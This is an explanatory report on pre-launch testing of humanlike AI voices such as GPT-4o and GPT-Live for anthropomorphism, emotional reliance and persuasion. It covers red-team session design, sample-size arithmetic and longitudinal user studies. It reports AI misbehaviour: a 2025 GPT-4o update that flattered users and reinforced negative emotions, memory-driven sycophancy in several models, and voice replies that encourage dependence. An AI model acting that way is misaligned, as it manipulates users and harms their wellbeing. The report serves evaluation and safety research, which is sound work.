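# Testing humanlike AI voices for emotional reliance and persuasion before launch

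## What humanlike AI voices are and which risks were flagged

A humanlike AI voice is a computer-generated voice that can converse at roughly the pace of a human speaker, with shifts of tone, pauses and laughter. The most widely used example is the voice feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, for purposes ranging from language practice to bedtime stories.

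Before releasing a humanlike AI voice, a developer can check fairly directly whether it will read out dangerous instructions or imitate a real person, but its effects on the people who talk to it are harder to check. In August 2024, OpenAI raised concerns that people might treat GPT-4o's voice as human, come to depend on it emotionally, and let it sway their opinions.

### Three voice designs

ChatGPT's original voice feature used three programs in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third program read the reply aloud. The delay averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). The language model received only words, without the speaker's tone or any background noise. It also produced only text, so the voice couldn't laugh, sing or express emotion.

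GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, replaced the chain with a speech-to-speech model, a single neural network that takes in sound and produces sound. It responds in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, which OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares to human response times in conversation. The ChatGPT feature based on it, Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), still worked in turns. A small separate program, the turn detector, had to decide that the user had finished before the large model could begin. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the system cuts the user off if the detector fires too early and responds slowly if it fires too late. Because the detector relied on silence, a pause for thought could trigger an interruption.

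GPT-Live, which succeeded AVM in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it selects an action, such as talking, waiting or interrupting. One of these actions is the backchannel, the "mhmm" or "yeah" a listener says to show attention while someone else is speaking. Harder questions go to a separate reasoning model, GPT-5.5 at launch, while GPT-Live keeps the conversation going. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, traces the design to Moshi, a full-duplex model that the developer Kyutai released in 2024.

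Speed accounts for little of the difference between AVM and GPT-Live. Agora, a voice technology vendor, found GPT-Live only 205 milliseconds faster at the median. But its delays varied about a fifth as much, and it treated 1 of 60 false interruptions as real, compared with 22 for AVM. In OpenAI's own comparisons, human raters held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with each system and preferred GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two GPT-Live models, 75.7% of the time. Much of the added humanness therefore seems to lie in rhythm. The "mhmm", for example, serves only to show that someone is paying attention.

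These voices are also available outside ChatGPT. In September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, with the option of custom voices, according to its announcement *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. An updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT subscribers on 15 October and outside developers in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Test results from ChatGPT's nine preset voices may not apply to a product with a different voice and different instructions.

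### The May 2024 demonstration

OpenAI first showed the GPT-4o voice in public on 13 May 2024, in a live demonstration and videos. Many viewers found it oddly flirtatious. Grantham-Philips (2024), in *OpenAI says chatbot voice is ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’*, described the voice complimenting an employee on "rocking an OpenAI hoodie" in one video and answering praise with "oh stop it, you're making me blush" in another. Michigan Public (2024) also reported a "knowing, flirtatious tone" towards OpenAI staff during the live event.

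OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration, encouraging comparisons with *Her*, a 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Gizmodo treated the love story as a warning and complained that companies like OpenAI release such technology without considering the repercussions. Other critics objected to the gender stereotype of an eager, flattering female assistant. A week after the demonstration, OpenAI said it was pausing Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices at the time, because users had asked whether it copied Johansson. The company denied any imitation. The pause addressed the complaint about Johansson's likeness but not the question of how expressive voices in general might affect users.

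On 13 May OpenAI released only GPT-4o's text and image functions. It held the audio back for further work and promised a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who probe a model for harmful behaviour, tested successive versions from early March to late June, and anthropomorphism was among their topics. This testing began two months before the demonstration, so the bad press did not prompt it.

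### Section 5.1 of the GPT-4o system card

OpenAI published the card on 8 August 2024. Section 5.1, "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance", takes up less than a page in the chapter on societal impacts. Its premise is that audio makes interaction with the model more humanlike and may therefore make people more inclined to see human characteristics in it.

OpenAI also raised the risk of misplaced trust. Language models sometimes state falsehoods, called hallucinations, and users already believe some of them. A convincing human voice might make this worse, widening the gap between people's confidence in the model and its actual reliability. For example, people may be slower to check a wrong dosage or date when they hear it in a warm, assured voice than when they read it on a screen. OpenAI cited earlier research for this claim and presented no test of its own on GPT-4o.

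Users might form social relationships with the model and so need other people less. OpenAI said this could benefit lonely individuals but could also damage healthy relationships. A footnote adds that people might turn to the model "out of preference, or lack of optionality". This distinction matters because someone with nobody to talk to gives up little by talking to a machine, while someone with friends may end up spending less time with them. It also makes the effect harder to measure, since an average over all users could be near zero even if some people gained and others lost.

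OpenAI also suggested that prolonged use might change how people treat each other. GPT-4o let users interrupt it at any time, which would be rude between people, and users could carry that habit into conversations with others. The example applies less well to GPT-Live, which can also interrupt the user, but the general concern remains.

The last risk OpenAI raises comes from memory and tools. A model that completes tasks, stores personal details and brings them up later creates, in OpenAI's words, "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". This is the most awkward point in the section for a company that sells the product, because the feature people value may also deepen their dependence. Developers can train a model to stop giving bomb-making instructions with little effect on ordinary users, but they cannot simply remove a risk that comes from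 the feature those users value.

OpenAI hedged nearly every claim in the section with "may" or "might". The only supporting observation is that some early testers spoke to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, in exchanges that appeared benign to OpenAI. The company reported no measurements of emotional reliance, such as a questionnaire or a comparison between voice and text, and said it intended to study the matter further. The claims are best read as reasonable hypotheses, most of which researchers can test separately: whether voice increases anthropomorphism, whether anthropomorphism leads to misplaced trust or attachment, and whether attachment displaces human contact.

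OpenAI treated persuasion very differently in the same document. Red teamers had got the model to speak false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and some feared that these would convince more people in audio than in text, especially if delivered with emotion. Persuasion was then one of four categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating severe risks, and a "high" rating in any category would have blocked release until safeguards lowered it. OpenAI therefore ran an experiment on more than 3,800 people and rated the voice a low risk for persuasion. Emotional reliance was not one of the four categories, so it had no threshold at which the policy would have blocked the launch.

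### Three effects that can occur separately

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Emotional reliance is an unhealthy attachment to an AI system, or dependence on it, for emotional needs. Persuasion is a change of opinion caused by a message or conversation. The persuasive effect is the size of that change, measured as the difference in opinion between people who received the message and a comparison group who did not.

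Suppose Marta, a retired bookkeeper, is convinced that the voice assistant on her phone enjoys her company and gets bored when she talks about tax. She uses it for ten minutes a week to convert recipe measurements, would hardly notice if it disappeared, and has never changed her mind about anything because of it. Marta anthropomorphises the assistant without relying on it emotionally or being persuaded by it.

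Suppose instead that Marta knows she is talking to software, and says so when her sister teases her. She still talks to it for two hours every night because nothing else calms her. She has stopped returning her sister's calls, and a service outage leaves her distraught. A questionnaire about whether the assistant has feelings would miss her emotional reliance on it.

Suppose Marta thinks of the assistant as a talking encyclopedia and rarely uses it. She asks about a proposed tram line, listens to five minutes of argument, and switches from opposing the line to supporting it. If similar people who never had the conversation kept their old views, the assistant persuaded her, even though she feels no bond with it and doesn't imagine it has a mind. Without that comparison, the local newspaper might have changed her view instead.

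The effects may well reinforce one another in real life, and section 5.1 depends on the first encouraging the second. That causal claim needs testing, and an investigator who measures only one effect and assumes the others has not tested it.

Of the three terms, emotional reliance has the least settled meaning. OpenAI used it in an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card for "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT", but psychologists have not firmly established what counts as unhealthy. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots. The evidence did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and the reviewers described a wide spectrum of involvement. Emotional reliance is therefore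 a developer's working category rather than a diagnosis, and the same two hours a night that might harm Marta could comfort someone who is housebound.

### The model's replies and the user's life

When testing for these effects, a developer can examine the model's behaviour or changes in the user. The first kind of test checks whether the model responds to a given input by encouraging dependence, claiming to have feelings or manipulating the listener. The second checks whether, after a conversation or a month of them, the person feels, believes or does something different from what they would have otherwise.

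OpenAI's 2025 addendum uses the first kind of test. Another language model grades the replies, and the main figure is the share in which it finds no violation of company policy. This figure does not measure users' states. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) applies the same approach to voice, using audio from consenting users and synthetic speech, and includes emotional reliance among the graded categories. The persuasion experiment on GPT-4o is the second kind of test, because OpenAI surveyed people's opinions and followed up with them a week later.

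Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other. The assistant might kindly and correctly tell Marta every night to ring her sister. Each reply would pass, but she might keep talking to it for two hours because it is so kind. A clumsy declaration of love from the assistant would fail any grader but might only make her laugh. Voice widens this gap, since part of its appeal may not come from the words. In the GPT-4o tests, OpenAI scored only the text of the spoken output, except where a test concerned the sound itself, such as voice cloning. Uberti and Malkani explain that with GPT-Live, a brief "mm hmm" spoken over the user need not become a separate message in the written record of the conversation.

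OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025 distinguished two kinds of evidence. Offline tests use difficult conversations near the worst case, while online measurements track how common a risk is among real users and how their behaviour shifts. Online measurements are closer to the effect on users, but they still leave its cause uncertain. A rise in dependent-sounding conversations would be useful to know about, but it would not show whether the voice had made people dependent or whether people already inclined that way had sought it out.

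A product's stated purpose also doesn't determine how people use it. eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* noted that OpenAI insisted at launch that GPT-Live was an assistant and not a companion, but the article again raised the question of emotional reliance. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI reported grades for the model's replies but no measurements of change in users. The company said in its announcement that it would measure emotional reliance over the longer term through monitoring after the launch.

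## What red-team sessions can find, and why they miss effects that take weeks

The GPT-4o system card contains one observation about attachment to the voice, which came from people who tried the model before launch. Red-team testers can notice problems that nobody had thought to measure. Attachment is harder for them to notice because it usually develops through repeated use, and much of the evidence for it is in users' lives outside their conversations with the model.

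### The GPT-4o sessions

The 100 or more outside testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Their fields included psychology, anthropology and persuasion. OpenAI ran the work in four phases, starting with ten people who tested early versions of the model in single-turn conversations (one prompt and one reply). Thirty people worked on the second phase, which added longer exchanges, and 65 on the third. Testers in these first three phases used an internal tool. The last phase, with 65 testers, was the only one in which people talked to near-final versions in the phone app, in real time, as a customer would.

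Testers who stop after one exchange miss much of the humanlike behaviour that appears within minutes, as well as effects that take weeks. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for 14 humanlike behaviours in five-turn conversations. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening reply. After one humanlike reply, a model's next reply was also more likely to be humanlike.

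OpenAI published one example of the bonding language it noticed in early testing: "This is our last day together." The company did not say whether the speaker was a red teamer or an internal user, how long that person had used the voice, or how many others talked in a similar way. It did not conclude that anyone had become emotionally reliant, or treat the apparently benign exchanges as evidence that longer use would be harmless. It concluded that the effects needed more study over longer periods, with more diverse users and independent researchers.

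That caution was reasonable, since the remark could have been sad, polite, a joke, or a test of whether the model would plead with the speaker to stay. In a later experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) let people say goodbye to a text chatbot at the end of a study, which took a little extra time. After a month of weekday conversations, 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the chatbot once, which implies that a little over a quarter of that group also said goodbye. Those who said goodbye were also sadder about parting, so a farewell is some evidence of attachment, though many people say goodbye after a single conversation.

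### Three rounds with GPT-Live

By 2026, emotional reliance had become a separate red-teaming category. OpenAI had internal and external testers start with a version of GPT-Live that had received no safety training, which gave it a baseline. Two more rounds followed as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The testers worked without the separate monitoring systems that can interrupt or end a conversation in the finished product, so they were testing the model's own behaviour.

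When testers find nothing wrong with a finished model, a baseline test from before its safety training helps show whether the training worked or there was never a problem. OpenAI found that its early model already followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation, but that emotional reliance, sexual content and self-harm needed work, so it prioritized them. The testers evidently found something about emotional reliance that was visible within a session, most likely replies that encouraged it.

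OpenAI reported that the later rounds confirmed its safeguards were robust. It published no counts, session lengths or sample conversations from those rounds, so readers can't judge how much the safeguards improved. The finding also concerns how the model replied under pressure, and OpenAI did not report measuring whether the testers became attached.

### How to design a more useful session

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out several choices involved in a red-team campaign: who the testers are, which version they use, through what interface and with what instructions, and how they document their findings. Subject experts are the obvious testers for most risks, but to test for attachment, a developer also needs people who resemble the users it is worried about, such as those who live alone or already talk to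 a chatbot every day. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, Kirk and colleagues found that a third had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support during the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought such conversations.

The developer should record each tester's history with AI companions before the first session. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, invited users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI to talk to a plain text chatbot once a week for four weeks. On every measure, people's feelings about their own companion predicted how they rated the new chatbot. A tester who seems attached to a new voice after half an hour may have brought much of that response from another product.

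Testers also need to come back more than once. Hwang and colleagues found that the gap between the plain chatbot and people's own companions widened on 16 of 22 measures in the second week, then began to close in the third. On attachment, the plain chatbot trailed by 0.30 points after the first session, 0.79 after the second, 0.37 after the third and 0.24 after the fourth. A developer who invited testers back only once might conclude that the chatbot's appeal was fading when it was about to recover. Some of the recovery may be due to dropout, since only 84 of the 110 people who began were still taking part in week four.

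A tester can play a persona, such as a recent widower who calls every night, and return in the same role with a continuing story. This shows how the model treats a vulnerable person without exposing one to an untested system. It reveals very little about whether users become attached, because the tester is only pretending to be lonely. Developers therefore need some testers to play personas and others to talk as themselves.

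Red-team sessions should run with memory switched on, and the developer can fill it in advance. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs stored memories with new questions, and human reviewers check that the pairs are realistic. It tests whether a model bends its answer towards a user's stored beliefs when those beliefs are irrelevant to the question. A voice tester could adapt this method to test for emotional reliance. Suppose the memory records that Marta, the retired bookkeeper, once called the assistant the only one who understands her. The tester, playing Marta, then asks whether to accept a neighbour's dinner invitation. A reply that dwells on how well the assistant knows her would be worth logging.

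Ahmad and colleagues list what to document: the prompts and replies, the type of problem, its severity and the tester's reasons for the rating. They expect these records to grow more elaborate as conversations become longer and include more than text. Records of voice tests should include the audio, because a transcript may leave out a sigh, a laugh or a well-timed "mhmm". They should also note who ended the conversation and whether the tester had meant to stop earlier. Between sessions, the tester can report how often they wanted to talk to the model again.

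The categories in the log affect what the developer can learn from it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classified harms among users of AI companions. Dependency came up 19 times, general negative emotions 37 times, and anger 14 times. Of the forms of reliance, treating the AI as a genuine companion most often accompanied harm. These are counts of coded instances, so they don't show how common each harm is among users in general. But they suggest that a log with a single category for "dependence" would miss many harms.

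Attachment testing also creates a conflict between protecting testers and learning from them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes sessions in which people probed models for stereotypes about their own groups. The researchers limited each person to one 45-minute block, had a counselling psychologist watch for distress, and paid in full anyone who stopped early. They did not test which safeguards helped. A single 45-minute session suits a tester reading insults, but an attachment study needs repeated exposure. The researchers also call for long-term follow-up, which fits attachment testing better because a phone call a month later could help a tester in difficulty and reveal a late effect.

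### Too little exposure

Even a well-designed session gives the tester only a small fraction of the contact a regular user has. To measure the difference this can make, Kirk and colleagues adjusted a text model to be warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. One group talked to a version of it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another group had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

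Among people who talked to the AI daily, the warmer versions raised the stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the colder versions. Among people who had one conversation, the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Belief that AI systems really are conscious followed the same pattern, with a difference of 4.9 points after a month and 0.9 after one conversation. A developer who tested only single sessions would have missed both effects.

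Sadness at the end of conversations also grew over the month, by about two points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so the approaching goodbye may partly explain it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the daily and single-conversation groups, so comparisons between those groups are less reliable than comparisons between warm and cold versions. Because everyone typed, the results can't show how quickly a voice would produce the same changes.

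Repeated use doesn't always create a habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 40 of the 65 word-game players said they had kept playing for at least a few days. Only 14 of the 65 chatbot users said they had kept talking to the chatbot, and six were still doing so. This is good evidence against the idea that daily contact becomes a habit for most people, but weaker evidence about a small minority. A habit is also different from an attachment, since someone might keep playing word games out of boredom, or stop using a chatbot and still miss it.

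### Novelty and the 5-to-10-minute preference tests

People also talk to an AI about different things at first than they do later. *Deco* (2026), which turned people's cherished objects into AI companions, included a seven-day trial with 17 participants. Over the week, they sent fewer messages asking about the companion's identity, such as "what's your story?", and more about their own lives. At the end, several asked for extra time before deleting the app. Red teamers have less opportunity to make that shift because their job is to keep probing.

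People may not know at the start what they will later use a system for. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) created an AI character to help prepare for a job in healthcare and gradually came to call it a friend. Another began by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up using several chatbots for emotional support. Other interviewees became less attached over time. A first session with any of them would have been a poor guide to the later relationship.

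Novelty can also inflate a product's appeal, and OpenAI's preference tests compared GPT-Live with AVM for only five to ten minutes. OpenAI asked people about their overall preference, the turn-taking, the interruptions, the flow and how natural the conversation felt. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that the smaller GPT-Live model, which free users get by default, won 69.2% of the comparisons, and the larger one won about three-quarters. These results indicate whether a first conversation feels better, but they can't show whether people will still prefer the new voice after a month or find it harder to stop using it.

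The conversations in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were just as short, but people had about 20 of them. They rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. GPT-Live's advantage might last longer because not being cut off in mid-sentence is a practical benefit. In the same text trial, people's ratings of helpfulness held steady over the month. OpenAI could check by inviting the same raters back every day for four weeks. It would also learn whether liking and attachment move together, since they did not always do so in the text trial.

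### Testers who differ from the people most at risk

A paid tester has a set task and finishing time, while a lonely user may pick up the phone at two in the morning because nobody else is awake. Asking testers to talk for longer, even two hours a night, would not remove this difference. Heavy use is worrying partly because the person chose it or found it difficult to stop, whereas testers would be following a work schedule.

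Heavy users also seem to change in ways that lighter users may not. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using the service, used the chatbots more for companionship, and told them more about themselves. Testers may miss these changes if their panel includes few heavy users, however carefully they write up their sessions.

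Experts can judge the model's replies well, but their own reactions are a poor guide to how users will react. A psychologist looking for signs of manipulation is on guard against it, and may respond less warmly to a kind voice than an ordinary customer would.

### Memory that accumulates

A new account has no history, and a model's behaviour can change as the history grows. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real text conversations from 38 American college students, with an average of 90 messages each. They then asked several models for personal advice, with and without these conversations as context, and measured sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

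A short memory profile of the user increased sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout was unaffected by the profile but became 25% more sycophantic when given the user's actual conversations. It also became 15% more sycophantic after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so personal details can't be the whole explanation. Newer models have replaced most of these, and the figures may not apply to them. But because the effect varies between models, a developer can't assume that a new account behaves like one somebody has used for two weeks.

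It is less clear that memory makes users more attached. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations and gave others one that could not. Participants easily noticed the difference. Those whose chatbot had a memory saw it as slightly more of a friend, by three points out of 100, but memory had no effect on most measures. The two studies are compatible because one measured the model's replies and the other measured users' reactions. It therefore makes sense for a red team to look first for changes in the replies, which it can find in an afternoon by loading the model's memory. It is still unknown whether users respond to those changes over many months.

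### Outcomes outside the conversation

If Marta stops returning her sister's calls, recordings of her conversations with the assistant may not show it. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users directly about their social lives. At the follow-up, people more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link between chatbot use and lower well-being through reduced contact was statistically significant but very small, at about 0.02 of a standard deviation.

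The direction of cause is also uncertain because the researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey. Some users may have turned to a chatbot after losing company. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Developers can still use the study by asking testers in a weekly questionnaire how many hours they spent with friends, which transcripts would not show.

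Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for long-term well-being, cite families who described weeks of mounting reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep. In these accounts, the harm rarely came from a single terrible reply. If it came from many small encouragements, a reviewer could approve almost every reply and still miss it. These are reports of the worst outcomes, so they don't show how common such harm is.

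Short tests can overstate benefits for similar reasons. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites an analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support. On average, symptoms of depression and anxiety improved in the short term, but there was no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) notes that companies in medicine and car manufacturing study effects on people during development and after release.

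### What 100 testers can rule out

Even if a session revealed attachment perfectly, 100 testers would be too few to find a rare problem reliably. Suppose 0.15% of users are affected, a rate OpenAI has estimated for signs of heightened attachment among weekly ChatGPT users. A tester drawn at random then has a 99.85% chance of being unaffected. The chance that all 100 are unaffected is 0.9985 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 86%. The chance of including at least one affected person is therefore:

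1 − (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14, or 14%

To have a 95% chance of including one, a developer would need about 2,000 testers.

The second calculation starts from the result. Suppose the developer tests 100 people and finds no cases. How common could the problem still be? The usual approach is to find the rate, p, at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03, or 3%

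If there are no cases among 100 testers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Roughly 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, and 3% of them would be 4.5 million. Even 0.15% would be 225,000. These totals only illustrate the scale, since many of those people just dictate messages.

The real GPT-4o testing gives less assurance than this, because only 65 people used the phone app in the final phase. For a problem that affects 0.15% of users, the chance of including an affected person falls to about 9%. A clean result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%. Imperfect detection reduces the assurance further. If only one in five affected people would show any sign during a session, even 100 testers would have a 3% chance of revealing the same problem, and a clean result would be compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

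All of these figures assume that testers were chosen independently and at random from the people who will use the product. But OpenAI recruited people for their expertise and languages, so a lonely person who might use the voice every night had little chance of being included. If experts are less prone to attachment than ordinary users, a clean result is even less reassuring than the figures suggest. Testing only companion-app users would probably overstate the risk. Adding more experts, even 2,000 of them, wouldn't correct the bias because it would only make the estimate for experts more precise.

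A single session can also come too early to detect emotional reliance. Someone who would become reliant after six weeks is not yet reliant on the first day, so even a perfect detector would find nothing.

### Sessions as a way to discover risks

Defenders of red teaming can reply to these calculations that sessions are meant to discover risks, and that other methods can estimate how common those risks are. Ahmad and colleagues largely agree. They list discovering new risks among the main goals of red teaming, and say it is especially useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet. They also warn that results from one point in time may not hold for an updated model, and they name research on the impacts of AI systems as a separate tool.

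Red-team sessions can work well for finding unexpected failures. While testing GPT-4o, for example, red teamers found rare cases in which the model replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. A single recording was enough to prove that this could happen. OpenAI then built a classifier to detect the wrong voice and stop the conversation. OpenAI didn't need to know how often the problem would occur among millions of users before deciding to fix it.

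One remark about a last day together is weak evidence of emotional attachment, but red-team sessions can still identify risks that need more study. The GPT-4o sessions gave OpenAI reason to suspect attachment, and the company published that suspicion with a call for longer studies. Red-teaming becomes misleading when a developer treats a lack of findings as evidence of safety, or has no further test ready to follow up a warning sign.

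The second of these happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o's text behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt before launch that the model was "slightly" off. The company's automated tests looked good, however, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy. It was also researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of its release approval process, more than eight months after the GPT-4o system card had raised the issue. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people and reinforced their negative emotions.

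## Measuring whether a voice makes people treat the system as human

Attachment can take weeks to develop, but people form an impression of a voice during a single conversation. A developer can therefore test for anthropomorphism before launch by having similar groups of people talk to different versions of a voice and report how human it seemed. The results depend heavily on which features differ between the versions and which measure the developer chooses.

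### Features of sound, timing and wording

*Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) separates the sound of a system from the content of its replies. Sound includes tone, pitch, accent and hesitations such as "um", and audible breaths also count. Listeners infer a speaker's age, height, personality and mood from voice alone. Content includes claims to have feelings or opinions, expressions of empathy, stories about family or food, and the word "I".

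A chatbot can deny being human in language that makes it sound human. In one example, a user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. The chatbot replies that it has no emotions, but it uses the first person and claims to "understand" that many people enjoy the sensation.

Timing is another feature that transcripts usually omit. A system can say the same sentence in the same tone after a pause of a third of a second or three seconds, and it can interrupt the user or wait for them to finish.

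Abercrombie and colleagues compare humanness to a painted face, which emerges only from many marks together. If they are right, removing one feature, such as breathing sounds, may change little, so developers need to test features in combination.

Listeners can describe the cues they use, but those cues often mislead them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) asked people whether recordings of the kind a telephone scammer might use were human or AI. They listened for stumbles, rhythm and emotion. "He faltered in the speech at least once," one remarked. Some took clear speech as a sign of AI. Most listeners judged six of the eight AI recordings to be human and five of the eight human recordings to be AI.

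### The same words as text and as speech

Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, ran four experiments in which people read a script or heard someone speak it, then judged whether a human or a computer had created it. People were more likely to say a human had created the script when they heard it, even if a computer had written it. Watching a subtitled video of the speaker without the voice did not have this effect. When the speakers removed the natural variation in pace and intonation, people were no more likely to say a human had created the script when they heard it than when they read it.

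That last result matters most for a product like GPT-4o. It suggests that reading text aloud is not enough to make it seem human, and that the effect comes mostly from the expressive qualities of speech. In a 2017 follow-up on political disagreements, Schroeder et al. found that opponents seemed more humanlike to people who heard their views than to people who read them.

However, both sets of experiments used human speakers, and the 2016 question about who created a script has an obvious answer for anyone who has just opened ChatGPT. A user can know that a computer produced the words and still respond to the voice as though somebody were there, so measuring that response requires other questions.

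### Questionnaires on humanness, mind and trust

Many researchers use the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for studies of robots. In its anthropomorphism section, people rate a system on five-point scales between opposites such as "fake" and "natural". This takes a minute and makes it easy to compare two versions of a voice. But a person who chooses "humanlike" may mean only that the voice is a good imitation.

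A more direct way to measure perceived mind is to ask people whether they believe a system can think, feel or be conscious. Their answers don't always match their ratings of how human it seems. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment that gave a chatbot a more humanlike design and a more sociable conversational style. Ratings rose on seven of ten traits, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness. A developer who wants to know whether a voice makes people believe the system has a mind therefore has to ask about that separately.

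People can report only what they notice and are willing to admit. Abercrombie and colleagues describe anthropomorphism as a mostly automatic reaction to cues rather than a considered belief. Someone might rate a system "not at all conscious" on a questionnaire and still feel rude for hanging up on it.

Trust ratings are useful because misplaced trust was one of OpenAI's worries about GPT-4o. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites 2019 research in which a realistic voice produced more emotional trust and a stronger sense of someone's presence than a synthetic one. But high trust is not a problem if the system deserves it. To detect misplaced trust, a developer needs to include some wrong answers in the test and compare how often people accept them from each voice.

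### What thanking and disclosing can show

Researchers can also look at what people do. If Marta, the retired bookkeeper, thanks the assistant for converting a recipe, she may be treating it as a person, repeating a habit, or signaling that she has finished. A count of thank-yous therefore means little for a single voice, but it becomes informative if people randomly assigned an expressive voice thank the assistant more often than people assigned a flat one.

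Disclosure, or how much people reveal about themselves, is harder to interpret. People may confide in a system because it seems like a friend or because they feel that no human is judging them. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people disclosed more in text than by voice. If disclosure simply measured perceived humanness, Schroeder and Epley's results would lead us to expect more disclosure by voice.

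Data from ordinary use suggest the opposite. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that most of its automated indicators of emotional conversation appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. But those users chose between voice and text themselves, so people who wanted an emotional conversation may have been more likely to choose voice.

Another measure uses the words people choose when they describe the system afterwards. A program called AnthroScore estimates whether human pronouns such as "she" or non-human ones such as "it" would fit better in the description. This can show that someone thinks of the system as human even if they would deny it in a questionnaire. A weakness with voices is that people may write "she" only because the voice sounds female.

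### Expressive voices compared with flat ones

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, compared an expressive synthetic voice with a flat one. Their 81 participants, most under 35, read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard an AI recommendation in German. The expressive voice breathed audibly and said "ähm". The flat voice gave the same explanations at a lower pitch and a slightly slower pace. Each participant completed four cases with each voice.

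People rated the expressive voice as more human, natural, warm and trustworthy, but no more competent. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases, with no significant difference between the voices. The gap in people's confidence between hearing agreement and hearing disagreement differed by only 0.05 points between the voices on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.24). This is fairly good evidence that the choice of voice didn't have a large effect on confidence. The estimate for changed diagnoses was much less precise, so a meaningful difference there remains possible.

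The result shows why a rating of trustworthiness can't replace a test of what people do. It is weaker evidence about the voices of 2026, because participants found even the expressive voice fairly artificial and heard prepared recommendations instead of conversing with either voice. The voices also differed in pitch, speed, breath, hesitations and the software that produced them, so the higher humanness rating can't be credited to any one feature.

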